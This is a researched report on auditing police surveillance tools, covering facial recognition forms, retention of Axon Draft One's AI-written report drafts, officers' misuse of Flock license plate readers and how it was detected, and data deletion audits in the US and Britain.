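The Los Angeles police use the same county database, and their records were far better. For its 2022 review, the inspector general's office took a random sample of 77 of the department's 380 face searches from the second quarter of 2021, plus all six searches of mugshot systems in other California counties. It ran nine tests on these 83 searches and the 39 employees who made them.

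Every user had attended the required training and had a role in criminal investigations. Investigators had completed the required form for 77 of the 83 searches, and all 77 forms included the purpose, the result, a case number and the other required details. Five of the six missing forms belonged to one employee on injury leave, who completed them after returning to work. A further sample of 25 searches from the end of 2021 had no missing forms.

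The inspector general couldn't test whether investigators followed the most specific restriction on the searches, which covered where the images came from. Department policy prohibited searches using sketches or images from body cameras, patrol car cameras and officers' phones. A state law also barred the use of facial recognition with officers' cameras. The form recorded whether the person in the photo was a suspect, witness or victim, but not the source of the photo. An investigator could have submitted a frame from a body camera, filled in the form truthfully and passed all of the inspector general's tests.

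The inspector general concluded that the documentation indicated compliance with the department's order on facial recognition. That order also prohibited those images, but the tests supported only the conclusion that trained investigators had run the searches and filled in their forms.

The policy also prohibited police from detaining or arresting someone based on a match alone, but the form had no question about what other evidence the investigator had found. Investigators could select results such as "assisted in suspect identification", which they recorded 391 times in 2021, but they had no space to explain what had happened next. Only four of the 25 searches in the later sample appeared in the case notes, so the inspector general couldn't verify the recorded results. The department also had no procedure for tracking mistaken matches that contributed to a stop or an arrest.

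A separate problem came from the software, which overwrote the previous digital form each time an investigator ran another search for the same case. Nobody could recover the earlier forms. The department's own inspectors noticed this while checking all 380 searches. The department had fixed it by June 2022, and the inspector general confirmed the fix in the later sample. The department's inspection also led it to temporarily suspend two employees' access to the database, so incomplete paperwork could have consequences.

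The inspector general recommended that the form record each image's source, location, date and time, and that future inspections verify those details. It also asked for a description of the evidence supporting any match that identified a suspect. The report came out on December 13, 2022, and the state's ban expired on January 1, 2023, which left the department's own policy as the main restriction on those images.

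### Do AI report-writing tools keep the model's draft?

Police departments now also use AI to write reports, and the AI's original output can be missing from the records. Draft One, made by the camera company Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, add anything the microphone missed, and sign a statement that the report matches the officer's recollection. To check whether officers actually review the drafts, an auditor would want to compare the AI's draft with the submitted report.

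In July 2025 EFF reported that Draft One, which drafts police reports, didn't save its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window, the original was gone. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the software and which from the officer. If a report contained a false claim, the officer could blame the software, and nobody could check whether the software had written it.

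Axon deliberately chose not to save Draft One's original drafts. One of its product managers told a panel that the "last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon executive compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every draft they type. The comparison is weak because officers write those drafts themselves, while Draft One generates text that a person is supposed to check as a safeguard. The original draft is the best evidence of whether that check happened.

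Some departments couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida required a disclosure in each report, so its staff searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-written reports, Axon exported the information from its internal tracking.

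California addressed the problem in Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 10, 2025 (KVPR, 2025). The law, Penal Code section 13663, took effect in January 2026. Police must state in the report that they used AI and name the program. They must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Utah's earlier law dealt with disclosure, which helps people find AI-written reports but doesn't show them what the AI wrote.

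EFF pointed out that unless Axon changed its product, departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon changed the product, and its *Draft One User Guide* describes a feature, announced for December 2025, that saves the original draft and lets administrators download it. The guide also describes a usage report covering every user in a department, which EFF hadn't found in the earlier documentation.

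The draft-saving feature is off by default, and it still was in the guide's revision of May 18, 2026. Axon's stated reason is that departments may need to update their retention policies first. The setting makes a large difference to what an auditor can see:

| Does the software keep it? | Draft saving off | Draft saving on |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the user and the recordings behind the draft | Yes | Yes |
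| Incident type, charge level and whether police made an arrest | Yes | Yes |
| The officer's signed statement | Yes | Yes |
| The model's original draft | No | Yes |
| Successive versions as the officer edits | No | No |
| Notes the officer typed or spoke to the model beforehand | No | No |

Draft One's log, for example, records the incident details, which help show whether a use was allowed. By default, Draft One refuses to write reports about felonies or arrests. If an officer is refused and then changes the incident details to get a draft, the log keeps both attempts, so a supervisor can see that the officer may have evaded the rule.

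A California department can still lose drafts with the feature on. One option deletes a draft when the department deletes the footage it was based on. If the department keeps its reports longer than its footage, the draft will be deleted too early. Axon warns such departments not to use that option.

Before the model writes a draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details, which Draft One works into the text. Axon's log shows that the officer added something, but not what. Suppose an auditor finds "he reached for his waistband" in both the saved draft and the final report. The auditor can tell that the sentence was there before the officer began editing. But if it isn't in the recording, the auditor can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model made it up.

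## Does anyone check the searches, and what happens when misuse is found?

A search log can expose misuse even when officers give vague reasons for their searches, because it also records who searched for which plate and how often. For example, the log would show an officer looking up the same car every night. But someone has to check for such patterns, and a run of scandals in 2026 showed that many American police departments hadn't been doing so.

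### Two counts of known misuse

In August 2026 The Washington Post reported that at least 50 law enforcement officers had faced criminal charges or official accusations over misuse of license plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The other 24 officers may have had similar motives, since the authorities didn't always say whom an officer had been looking for. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competing products.

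The reporters used police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims. Local news outlets had already covered many of the cases, and the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, had first compiled some of them. The count includes only officers whom authorities had charged or accused, so it excludes misuse that nobody noticed or that a supervisor dealt with quietly.

The Institute for Justice keeps a larger tally of automated license plate reader (ALPR) abuse, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The firm's announcement, *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), reported more than 140 examples at the database's launch on August 12. Jarrett's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers* (2026) counted 170 two weeks later, and a later version of the database lists 279. Misuse wasn't necessarily growing at that rate, because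 cases enter the database once they become public, and some involve searches from years earlier.

The database's 279 incidents also include camera errors and other problems, so they aren't comparable with the Post's 50 officers. One entry describes police in Lexington, Kentucky, arriving at an innocent couple's home with guns drawn after a camera misidentified their truck. Another covers at least 56 searches in Alexandria, Virginia, most of which lacked a case number or an adequate explanation. Those are documentation failures, and some or all of the searches may have been proper.

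A separate list, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), is closer to the Post's 26 cases. It had 14 cases in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, and has since grown to about 90. The institute has a stake in the issue, because it is suing San Jose, California, and Norfolk, Virginia, over their plate readers and wants courts to require a warrant for each search. But each entry links to a source, so readers can check it.

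### Who finds the misuse?

Marci Bakely, who lives near Atlanta, couldn't work out how her former boyfriend, Michael Steffman, always knew where she was. She searched her house for hidden cameras and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. Steffman was the police chief of Braselton, a nearby town. In July 2024 he texted her that he had looked her up on Flock and would never do it again.

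Bakely eventually learned from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws, that Steffman had looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. In August 2025 she asked for a restraining order, but a judge refused, saying she had no evidence of current stalking. The county sheriff's office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI), which arrested Steffman that November. He died before the case came to trial.

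An internal audit is a poor safeguard against misuse by a police chief, since the people who would run it work for him. The Institute for Justice's list also includes the chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, the sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, and the chief and deputy chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois.

Colleagues sometimes notice misuse, but they don't always report it. In Orange City, Florida, an officer saw a picture of a license plate on Jarmarus Brown's screen. The plate belonged to Brown's former girlfriend. The officer told Brown to stop searching for her car because he could get into trouble, according to an affidavit quoted in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. Brown said he would stop. In Chesterfield County, Virginia, by contrast, employees reported concerns about an intelligence investigator, whom authorities then arrested.

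Other discoveries happened by chance. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* reports that a San Francisco officer posted a picture of his wife's stolen car on social media, where an officer from a neighboring jurisdiction saw it. The San Francisco officer then came under investigation for using Flock to look for the car.

Reporters found several cases just by reading logs that the agencies had released and could have checked first themselves. A Washington Post reporter noticed unusual search patterns in Georgetown, Indiana, and police later arrested an officer for allegedly looking up his wife and a man she knew. Reporters at TCPalm, a Florida news site, spotted similar patterns in Pinellas County, where a deputy had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

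According to the Institute for Justice, internal investigations uncovered only a few of the stalking cases, and most came to light after victims went to the police. The Institute was already making the claim about victims in April, when its review covered 14 cases, and that claim may fit those early cases better than the newer ones. Most of the roughly 90 entries don't include how the case came to light. Among those that do, at least six list an internal audit as the source, five list a reporter, and a similar number list a victim.

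### Milwaukee's 179 "investigations"

Prosecutors allege that Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee police officer, ran 179 searches over about two months for the plates of a woman he was dating and her former partner. He gave "investigation" as the reason every time. According to the charging documents, neither plate was part of an active investigation.

That reason wouldn't have stood out, because Milwaukee police entered "investigation" more than 1,000 times in 2025, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin. The ACLU said this made it impossible to tell lawful searches from abuse. That is true of any single entry, but Ayala's 179 searches for two plates in two months averaged about three a day. A reviewer who sorted the log by plate could have noticed the repeated searches and asked him for a case number within the first week or two.

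The department found out only because one of the victims looked up a plate on Have I Been Flocked and complained in December 2025. Prosecutors charged Ayala in February 2026 with attempted misconduct in public office, a misdemeanor. He resigned a few hours before his first court appearance and pleaded not guilty.

The department then developed a statistical audit to look for unusual searches, according to Jannene of Urban Milwaukee. It also cut access from 370 officers to 100, which suggests that most of the 370 hadn't needed it. By early May it was investigating a second officer. Later that month it showed a local television station a sample of its audit results for the first time, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* (2026).

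That summer, prosecutors charged one of the department's internal affairs detectives, who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock. According to the criminal complaint, the detective had also used Flock to follow someone, and later admitted putting a GPS tracker on that person's car.

### What departments found once they looked

In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature that scans search logs for suspicious activity, such as repeated searches for one vehicle. By August about one in four agencies had turned it on. Some of the departments that started checking found misuse almost immediately, particularly in Georgia:

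- In Albany, an internal audit led the police department to fire five officers, and in July the GBI (2026) arrested all five. Flock (2026) presented the case as evidence that its audit records work.
- In Fayetteville, police noticed suspicious searches by three employees while they were still setting up and testing a new audit feature, according to the Fayetteville Police Department's *3 Fayetteville Police Officers Fired for Misusing the Flock Camera System* (2026).
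- In Gwinnett County, police gained a new auditing system in June. The department has since charged three officers and ended their employment, though it had arrested one of them in May, before the new system arrived (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*).
- In Hall County, the sheriff's office fired or forced out seven employees during an agency-wide audit, as reported in the Gainesville Times' *New records reveal more about 7 Hall sheriff's employees who left*.

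Some of these searches had been in the logs for a long time. A former deputy in Cherokee County, Georgia, allegedly misused the system between October 2023 and December 2025, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Hall County Flock audit exposes more unauthorized searches*. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his former girlfriend and people she knew. Even a list of each user's most-searched plates would have exposed a pattern that large.

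Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database in late August. Its officers may be no worse than those elsewhere. Georgia has made misuse of plate readers a crime, a state agency investigates it, and many departments there have recently checked their logs. A state where nobody checks would contribute few cases, even if misuse were common there.

Audits can also point to the wrong person. Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer with using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. The searches would have been logged under the colleague's name, so an auditor would have had to establish who made them. Parks's *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers* (2026) covers this case and those of four other officers. The city's police chief said the five officers' conduct had "crossed into criminal"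 territory.

Not every suspicious search is improper. Surprise, Arizona, suspended its license plate readers in August after a routine audit found an anomaly, and police put an officer on leave. Two weeks later they cleared him after finding that the anomaly was technical (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*). In McDonough, Georgia, police reviewed 32 searches flagged by an audit and judged them all legitimate, but didn't explain why they had been flagged (FOX 5 Atlanta, *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*).

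In November, police in Carrollton, Texas, put an officer on paid leave during an audit prompted by residents' concerns, as Brown and Freemon reported in *Carrollton police officer placed on leave amid audit on Flock camera activity* (2026).

### Atlanta's 79 searches

Atlanta's police reported the most reassuring figure. At the mayor's direction, the department reviewed its use of Flock, including all 115,578 searches its staff had run so far in 2026. On November 18 it announced that 99.93% of them complied with policy and training, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). It flagged the other 79 (0.07%) for further investigation, which it expected to finish within 60 days.

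The department considered 0.07% of the searches suspicious, but the true rate of misuse could differ. It would be lower if some of the 79 suspicious searches turn out to be legitimate, as all 32 did in McDonough, and higher if the audit missed improper searches among the other 115,499.

How likely that is depends on how the department chose the 79, which it didn't explain in its announcement. It is unlikely to have traced every search to a case file, which at ten minutes each would take more than 19,000 hours, or nearly ten people working full time for a year. It probably used some kind of filter instead. A filter for repeated searches of the same plate would have caught Ayala, but one for blank or odd reasons would have missed him because he always typed "investigation". Neither would reliably catch an officer who looked up a neighbor once and gave an ordinary reason.

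A rate per search also makes serious misuse look small. Ayala's 179 searches would be only 0.15% of Atlanta's total, yet they amount to tracking two people around a city for two months. It would be more informative to know how many officers made the 79 searches and how many people they looked up.

Police Chief Darin Schierbaum also said that plate searches were connected to 62.2% of the city's homicides in 2026. This is evidence that the tool is useful, but it doesn't show whether officers misuse it. Atlanta's most valuable change may be its new monthly audit, since repeating the same checks would at least show whether the number of suspicious searches is falling.

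### Is misuse rare?

Flock says officers who misuse its system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number" and the matter "truly a nonissue". Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, thinks some misuse is inevitable and acceptable in exchange for a tool that, by the company's count, supported more than a million criminal investigations in a year.

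The Post's figures of 46 cases among 140,000 users work out to about one case per 3,000 users. This counts only detected misuse, and many departments weren't trying to detect it. The Institute for Justice calls its list of stalking cases "almost certainly an undercount", partly because officers often give vague or inaccurate reasons for their searches. In Norfolk, officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of the city's 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

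Prosecutors have charged at least two of the about 370 Milwaukee officers with access, or roughly one in 185, which is some 16 times the national figure. Milwaukee is not a typical department, because a scandal prompted it to start looking, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much a national count could miss.

Coty Hall, a former officer in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department used the system improperly. Hall had just lost his job over 192 improper searches, so he had an obvious motive to say that others did the same. The police chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. That reply is convincing only if the audit was thorough.

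Flock's defenders also argue that the cases prove the safeguards work. Langley pointed out that investigators had used Flock's logs in the Steffman case, and Ulevitch credited the company with exposing some 40 officers who would otherwise have escaped punishment. A Flock spokesperson told The Marshall Project that nobody can alter the logs. This is a strength, especially when the suspect is a police chief who might otherwise delete the evidence. But in Braselton and Milwaukee, the misuse went on for months despite the logs, which helped prove it only after a victim became suspicious.

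Some police leaders share the critics' view. After his own audit ended with deputies losing their jobs, a Georgia sheriff said that law enforcement had failed as a profession and that Flock had "failed from the beginning" as a company (CBS News, *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*). Langley had told Forbes in 2025 that he didn't think it was Flock's job "to police the police", but after the Post's investigation the company said it would require stricter oversight (Newsroom America, *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network*, 2026).

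Most searches are probably proper, since police have many stolen cars and suspects to find. But nobody knows how many officers have misused the system at least once, and the known cases are only a minimum.

### What happens to the officers

Nearly all the officers on the Institute for Justice's stalking list faced criminal charges and lost their jobs. The list probably overstates how severe the usual response is, because it draws on news reports and public records, and an arrest is more likely to make the news than a reprimand.

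Some penalties were light. The sheriff's office in Fort Bend County, Texas, suspended a lieutenant for two days after he used Flock dozens of times to monitor several people, one of them in a "contentious familial relationship" with him. A sheriff's deputy in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, resigned with severance pay after investigators found he had tracked a colleague he was romantically involved with. Prosecutors charged him with two felonies about a year later, in August 2026.

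Sentences have varied widely too, as these five completed cases show:

| Place | What the officer did | Outcome in court | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside County, California | Used Flock while stalking his former fiancée; also hid a camera in her roommate's bathroom | Jury convicted him on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data | Six years in prison |
| Leechburg, Pennsylvania | Used a plate reader to track his wife | Pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression | About 11 months served in jail |
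| Orange City, Florida | Searched for his girlfriend and her relatives more than 100 times | Pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers | Five years' probation and a $618 fine |
| Kechi, Kansas | Used Flock to track his estranged wife | Pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking | 18 months' probation |
| Niceville, Florida | Ran 192 improper searches, some to track a former partner | Pleaded no contest to computer misuse, stalking and battery | Probation |

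The two officers who went to prison or jail had done, or were accused of doing, more than searching for plates. In the Pennsylvania case, a police report said the officer had confronted his wife with a gun, though he disputed its account. Their sentences are therefore a poor guide to what a court would impose for the searches alone.

Two criminal cases may lead to heavier penalties. A grand jury in Texas indicted the Lufkin officer on 100 felony counts, and a sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces more than 400 felony charges over about 6,000 searches. Both cases were still open when the Institute for Justice listed them.

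Officers accused of wrongdoing don't always lose access to the system. In Jerome County, Idaho, a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general about Sheriff George Oppedyk. According to his successor, Oppedyk looked up his wife's car several times a day over the following weeks. Oppedyk argued that he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general's office said it couldn't prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and that Idaho law didn't treat misuse of plate readers as a separate offense. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations. The department could have prevented this by closing his account.

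The public may also learn very little about what an officer did. In May 2026 police in Little Rock, Arkansas, fired an officer after an audit found that he had searched for his former girlfriend's license plates 28 times in ten days. In October the city suspended three more officers with pay, but the Institute for Justice's database doesn't name them and lists the misuse only as "unspecified". A resident can't tell whether the three followed former partners or looked up their own cars. Publishing the number of searches and the type of violation would answer much of that question without identifying anyone.

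### The San Jose officer who wasn't charged

In September 2026 police in San Jose, California, announced that they had fired an officer for helping his cousin, a domestic violence suspect, find the woman who had accused the cousin. While off duty, the officer searched Flock on his personal phone and gave his cousin the location of her vehicle. The cousin then used the location to track her down, according to ABC7's *San Jose police officer fired for allegedly sharing Flock camera data* (2026).

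The department referred the officer to the state commission that certifies police, which could bar him from police work anywhere in California. It also stopped officers from using the system on personal devices and said it was testing tools to flag suspicious searches. But by mid-September, prosecutors had not charged the officer or his cousin.

Steven Clark, a former prosecutor, blamed the lack of charges on a gap in the law. The officer had permission to use the database, so in Clark's view misusing it wasn't a crime, and the California statutes protecting confidential criminal databases may not clearly cover plate readers. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) also attributes the lack of charges at least partly to those statutes.

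Some California officers have been prosecuted despite the gap. The Riverside County deputy in the table went to prison, and an officer in Costa Mesa pleaded guilty to several criminal charges in April 2026 after using Flock to track his mistress. Prosecutors can charge an officer with stalking if he uses the searches to harass someone himself. Charging him is harder if he passes the results to someone else, even though the danger to the victim may be just as great.

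San Jose Mayor Matt Mahan and Vice Mayor Pam Foley proposed asking the state legislature to add criminal penalties for misusing license plate data. Foley said the city should be able to do more than fire an officer who misuses the data, according to KQED's *It's Not Illegal for California Police to Misuse Flock Data*. A criminal penalty would also give outside investigators a clearer reason to take up a case that a police department would rather handle itself.

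### Missouri orders monthly audits

On September 30, 2026, Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe issued an executive order requiring officers to state a "legitimate purpose" for each license plate reader search. Agencies must audit searches every month and delete records within 30 days unless they relate to an active investigation. Kehoe also asked lawmakers to make the rules state law, with "very serious consequences" for anyone who breaks them.

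The fixed schedule clearly improves on California's requirement for "periodic" audits. A monthly check could also have caught Ayala about halfway through his searches if the reviewer had looked for repeated plates.

Requiring officers to state a purpose will achieve less if they can give a one-word answer. DeFlock Joplin, a group in Missouri that campaigns against the cameras, obtained its city's search logs before the order. It found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs", and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. An auditor in Joplin could look for odd patterns every month, but nearly all the searches would have no case number to check.

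## Is data deleted when the policy says it will be?

Software can automatically apply a rule like Missouri's 30-day limit on plate records, because each record includes the date the camera made it. An administrator enters the retention period once, and the system deletes every record that reaches that age.

Deletion works well for the main archive, but data can outlast the retention limit in an exported copy, in a separate list or on the vendor's servers. Occasionally the software deletes something too early.

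### What the automatic setting doesn't reach

Police in St. Cloud, Minnesota, have two plate reader systems, according to Rampart Audit's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2026). Axon's cameras in patrol cars feed an archive that deletes plate sightings after 60 days, the maximum under state law. Flock's five fixed cameras feed another, which deletes them after 30. When investigators need a sighting for longer, someone exports it by hand to a separate evidence database, where it stays "until manually purged". The law allows this for active investigations, but automatic deletion doesn't apply to the exported copy, so someone has to remember to delete it when the case ends.

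Two more exceptions in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes* (2024) also depend on staff to find the right records and override the normal schedule. A person facing a criminal charge can ask the police in writing to keep sightings that might help the defense. A participant in the state's address confidentiality program, which protects people such as stalking victims, can ask the police to delete sightings without waiting 60 days.

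Some files have no automatic deletion at all, like the expired hot lists that the California State Auditor found in Marin and Sacramento.

Deleting data too early can also break the rules. Police in Sauk Rapids, Minnesota, had to keep body camera videos for at least 90 days, but an audit found that they deleted videos labeled "Test and Training Demo" sooner (KNSI, 2023). Losing training videos probably did little harm, but the same mistake with videos containing evidence could have damaged a prosecution or a defense.

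Britain came close to a more serious loss. Police there can keep the fingerprints and DNA of people they consider a national security risk, under orders that last up to five years. An independent commissioner reviews the orders, and the computer system marks the biometrics for destruction when an order expires. Whitelaw (2026) reports in *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* that while the commissioner's post was empty, from August 2024 to July 2025, counter-terrorism police noticed that some orders would expire before a senior officer could consider renewing them. Officials had to set up a process for returning those cases to police forces in time. The deletion system was working as the law required, but it relied on people making renewal decisions before the orders expired.

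### Austin's missing scan counts

Austin's city council allowed police to keep license plate data for up to seven days, with a few exceptions, according to a council document. This was the shortest period among the seven cities the Austin Office of the City Auditor compared. Dallas and Fort Worth kept data for 30 days, Houston for a year and San Antonio for two years.

The council also wanted to know how many plates the cameras had scanned during the trial. To count them, staff had to export data about the scans from Flock's system before the data was deleted. The police said Flock had told them it would keep this data for 30 days, but the system deleted it after seven. Staff also missed some exports. The resulting gaps lasted from half a day to several weeks and affected all three quarters that the auditors reviewed.

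The department filled the gaps with estimates of 13.8 million scans in the first quarter, 23.6 million in the second and 37.7 million in the third, or about 75 million in total. The auditors published these figures but said the number of Flock scans was impossible to verify. They could verify only the 11 million scans from Axon's in-car cameras, which the police activated in the third quarter. Even an exact total would have combined two measures, because Flock's cameras record a passing car once, while Axon's may record the same plate several times if a patrol car is behind it in traffic.

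According to the Austin Monitor, police and audit staff said confusion over how often to export the data also shortened the audit, from the planned year to nine months.

It did, however, accidentally test the seven-day rule. Department staff looked for a month of scan data and found only a week's worth. This is better evidence of deletion than a retention setting on a screen, though it can't rule out copies Flock might have kept elsewhere. Since November 11, 2024, the department has received the data automatically every week, and staff remove the plate numbers by hand before storing it for audits.

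### What should auditors be able to see afterwards?

Deleting sightings protects drivers, but it also destroys evidence that an auditor might need. Austin could have avoided much of this conflict by keeping daily counts of scans for years. The counts identify nobody, so keeping them would not have weakened the seven-day rule.

Plymouth, Minnesota, could have the same problem. Its public log of plate reader use consists of reports summarizing the data still within the 30-day retention period, according to Lembcke's *Independent Audit Report* (2025). Unless staff save each report, the older totals will disappear when the city deletes the plate sightings they summarize.

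Checking whether a camera misread a plate is harder because the auditor needs the image. Los Angeles stored images for at least five years, so the image would probably still exist there. Austin's auditors looked for mistaken matches in the forms that officers filled in after stops. By the time of the audit, the system would have deleted the images that led to those stops, unless someone had saved them as evidence.

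The usual compromise is to delete the sightings quickly but keep the search log much longer. The log covers only plates somebody looked up, so keeping it exposes far fewer drivers than keeping all the sightings.

Rampart Audit advised St. Cloud to keep its logs for at least 30 months. Minnesota requires an audit every two years, so this gives the auditor six months to work before the oldest entries expire. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Audit Protocols* gives a minimum of two years, or until any associated case is decided. Under Minnesota's schedule, a two-year log would be slightly too short, because if the auditor started two months after the audit period ended, the first two months of searches could already be gone.

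Keeping a log for a long time also has drawbacks. The log may record that an officer searched for a plate but not which sightings the search returned, although Minnesota requires the log to include both. It also preserves a list of people the police were interested in, including anyone an officer was stalking, so departments need to restrict access to the log as well.

### What Flock could keep under its contract

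Even if a police department deletes its own data on time, its contract may let the vendor keep some of it. Section 4.4 of Austin's contract gave Flock a "perpetual, royalty-free right and license" to use and distribute what the contract called aggregated data. The permitted purposes included improving Flock's products and "crime prevention efforts". The same section let Flock disclose the department's own data, including footage, so that law enforcement agencies could check it against hot lists or search it for investigations.

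The contract described aggregated data as anonymous, with personal identifying information removed, but it didn't define personal identifying information. If the term includes plate numbers, Flock could keep little more than statistics. Otherwise, Flock could keep a record of when and where a particular plate was seen, and anyone with access to vehicle registrations could look up the owner.

The auditors said Flock would legally have to share any retained data that could help an agency's investigation. They worried that the agency might want it for a purpose the council had ruled out, such as investigating someone's immigration status.

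The permission to disclose footage, which isn't limited to anonymous data, creates a different risk. This risk lies mainly within the seven days, because Flock can't disclose footage it has deleted. During that time, the clause could let Flock bypass the council's sharing rules, which required other agencies to submit a request and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The auditors found in the contract that Flock had a right to keep data, but they reported no case of Flock retaining or sharing Austin's data past the limit. However, the methods they listed didn't include searching Flock's storage. The police maintained that Flock deleted the data after seven days. The Austin Monitor reported that city lawyers acknowledged the contract was ambiguous and said they had raised concerns when they reviewed it. After Austin shelved the program, council member Mike Siegel said the city couldn't "just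 take their verbal assurances", according to Community Impact.

The auditors wanted the city to change the contract, but they put this in an "additional observation." Their only formal recommendation was about the department's audit procedures. In its written response, the department addressed the procedures but didn't mention the contract clause.

In April 2026 the council approved the TRUST Act, which requires it to review a surveillance technology's retention policies and privacy safeguards before deciding on the technology. This description comes from *Flock on Austin's path for safer public tech*, an Axios article that Flock sponsored. The review could catch an ambiguous clause before the city signs the contract, if it covers the contract as well as the policy.

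### Looking at the setting or looking for old data

Minnesota's audits make a useful comparison because every department faces the same 60-day limit but arranges its own audit. LOGIS's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Biennial Audit Results Report* (2025) covers St. Paul, and Code 4 Group's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Audit Report* (2024) covers the smaller city of Fridley. Together with the reports on Plymouth and St. Cloud, they show how differently auditors can test one rule:

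| Department | Auditor | How the auditor checked deletion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Paul, December 2025 | LOGIS | Read the policy and a screenshot from the police showing the 60-day setting | No exceptions found |
| Fridley, November 2024 | Code 4 Group | Checked the settings, then searched for plate data more than 60 days old | None retrievable; search logs still available |
| Plymouth, November 2025 | Lembcke | Queried Flock's system for data more than 30 days old | None found |
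| St. Cloud, April 2026 | Rampart Audit | Had a police lieutenant run reports for data more than 60 days old in Axon's archive and 30 days old in Flock's | None found |

All four departments passed, but the evidence for St. Paul is weaker because it is a screenshot, which shows only what the setting was when someone took it. An administrator could have changed the setting the week before, or the software could have failed to delete some of the data. Searching for old data directly tests whether it was deleted, and takes little time. In St. Cloud, police needed 75 minutes in the plate reader systems to retrieve everything the auditors requested for the whole audit, including these reports.

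Still, the two reports in St. Cloud covered the plate archives but not the evidence database that held the exported copies, so the searches could have missed old data there. The auditor could have picked some exported sightings and asked whether each investigation was still active, but Rampart Audit's report doesn't describe such a test. A department that knows when the auditor is coming could also delete old data the day before, so an unannounced search would be more convincing.

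Copies on a vendor's servers are harder to check, since an ordinary search through the police software may not reach them. Many vendors hire outside assessors to examine their security and data handling, and customers can ask for the assessors' reports. City of Minneapolis auditors found that the city's police met the state's deletion rule but had never requested these reports for their plate reader system. The auditors warned that weaknesses in the vendor's data retention might therefore go unnoticed.

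### Britain's custody photographs

Minnesota's 60-day limit depends mostly on a date that the system already has. Police in England and Wales have struggled for more than a decade to apply a deletion rule that depends on the outcome of the case against the person in the picture.

UK police photograph people in custody and upload many of the images to the Police National Database, where officers can search them with facial recognition. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*, the High Court ruled in 2012 that keeping these images was unlawful because the police treated people without convictions the same as convicted people. A 2017 Home Office review advised forces to check their images regularly and delete those they no longer needed. People could also ask the police to delete their photographs.

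The biometrics commissioner, an independent official, then inspected 17 police forces over two years. Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they're cleared* reports that 11 of them reviewed and deleted custody images only when someone asked. These forces clearly failed to follow the review's advice, and the commissioner found this by asking how they worked instead of accepting that they had a policy.

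In 2023 the outgoing commissioner, Fraser Sampson, estimated that police still held "well over" three million photographs of people they had never charged. Sampson had been told that the database couldn't delete images in bulk. He replied that this "can't possibly be a defence because you built it", Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Sampson was right that the police were responsible for their own database, but a bulk delete function would have solved only part of the problem. The database doesn't link custody images to individual crime records, so staff can't find everyone who was never convicted without matching each photograph to the outcome of the case. The Home Office considered a general clear-out in 2017 and decided it wasn't practical. Big Brother Watch's *Police are unlawfully retaining images of innocent people for facial recognition searches* (2024) disputes this, arguing that Police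 Scotland has shown removal is possible.

Sampson's successor, Tony Eastaugh, warned that police could still use millions of unlawfully kept images for facial recognition. Officers can search about 19 million custody images and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, a test of the database's matching software. An innocent person's photograph can therefore keep appearing as a possible match when police investigate new crimes.

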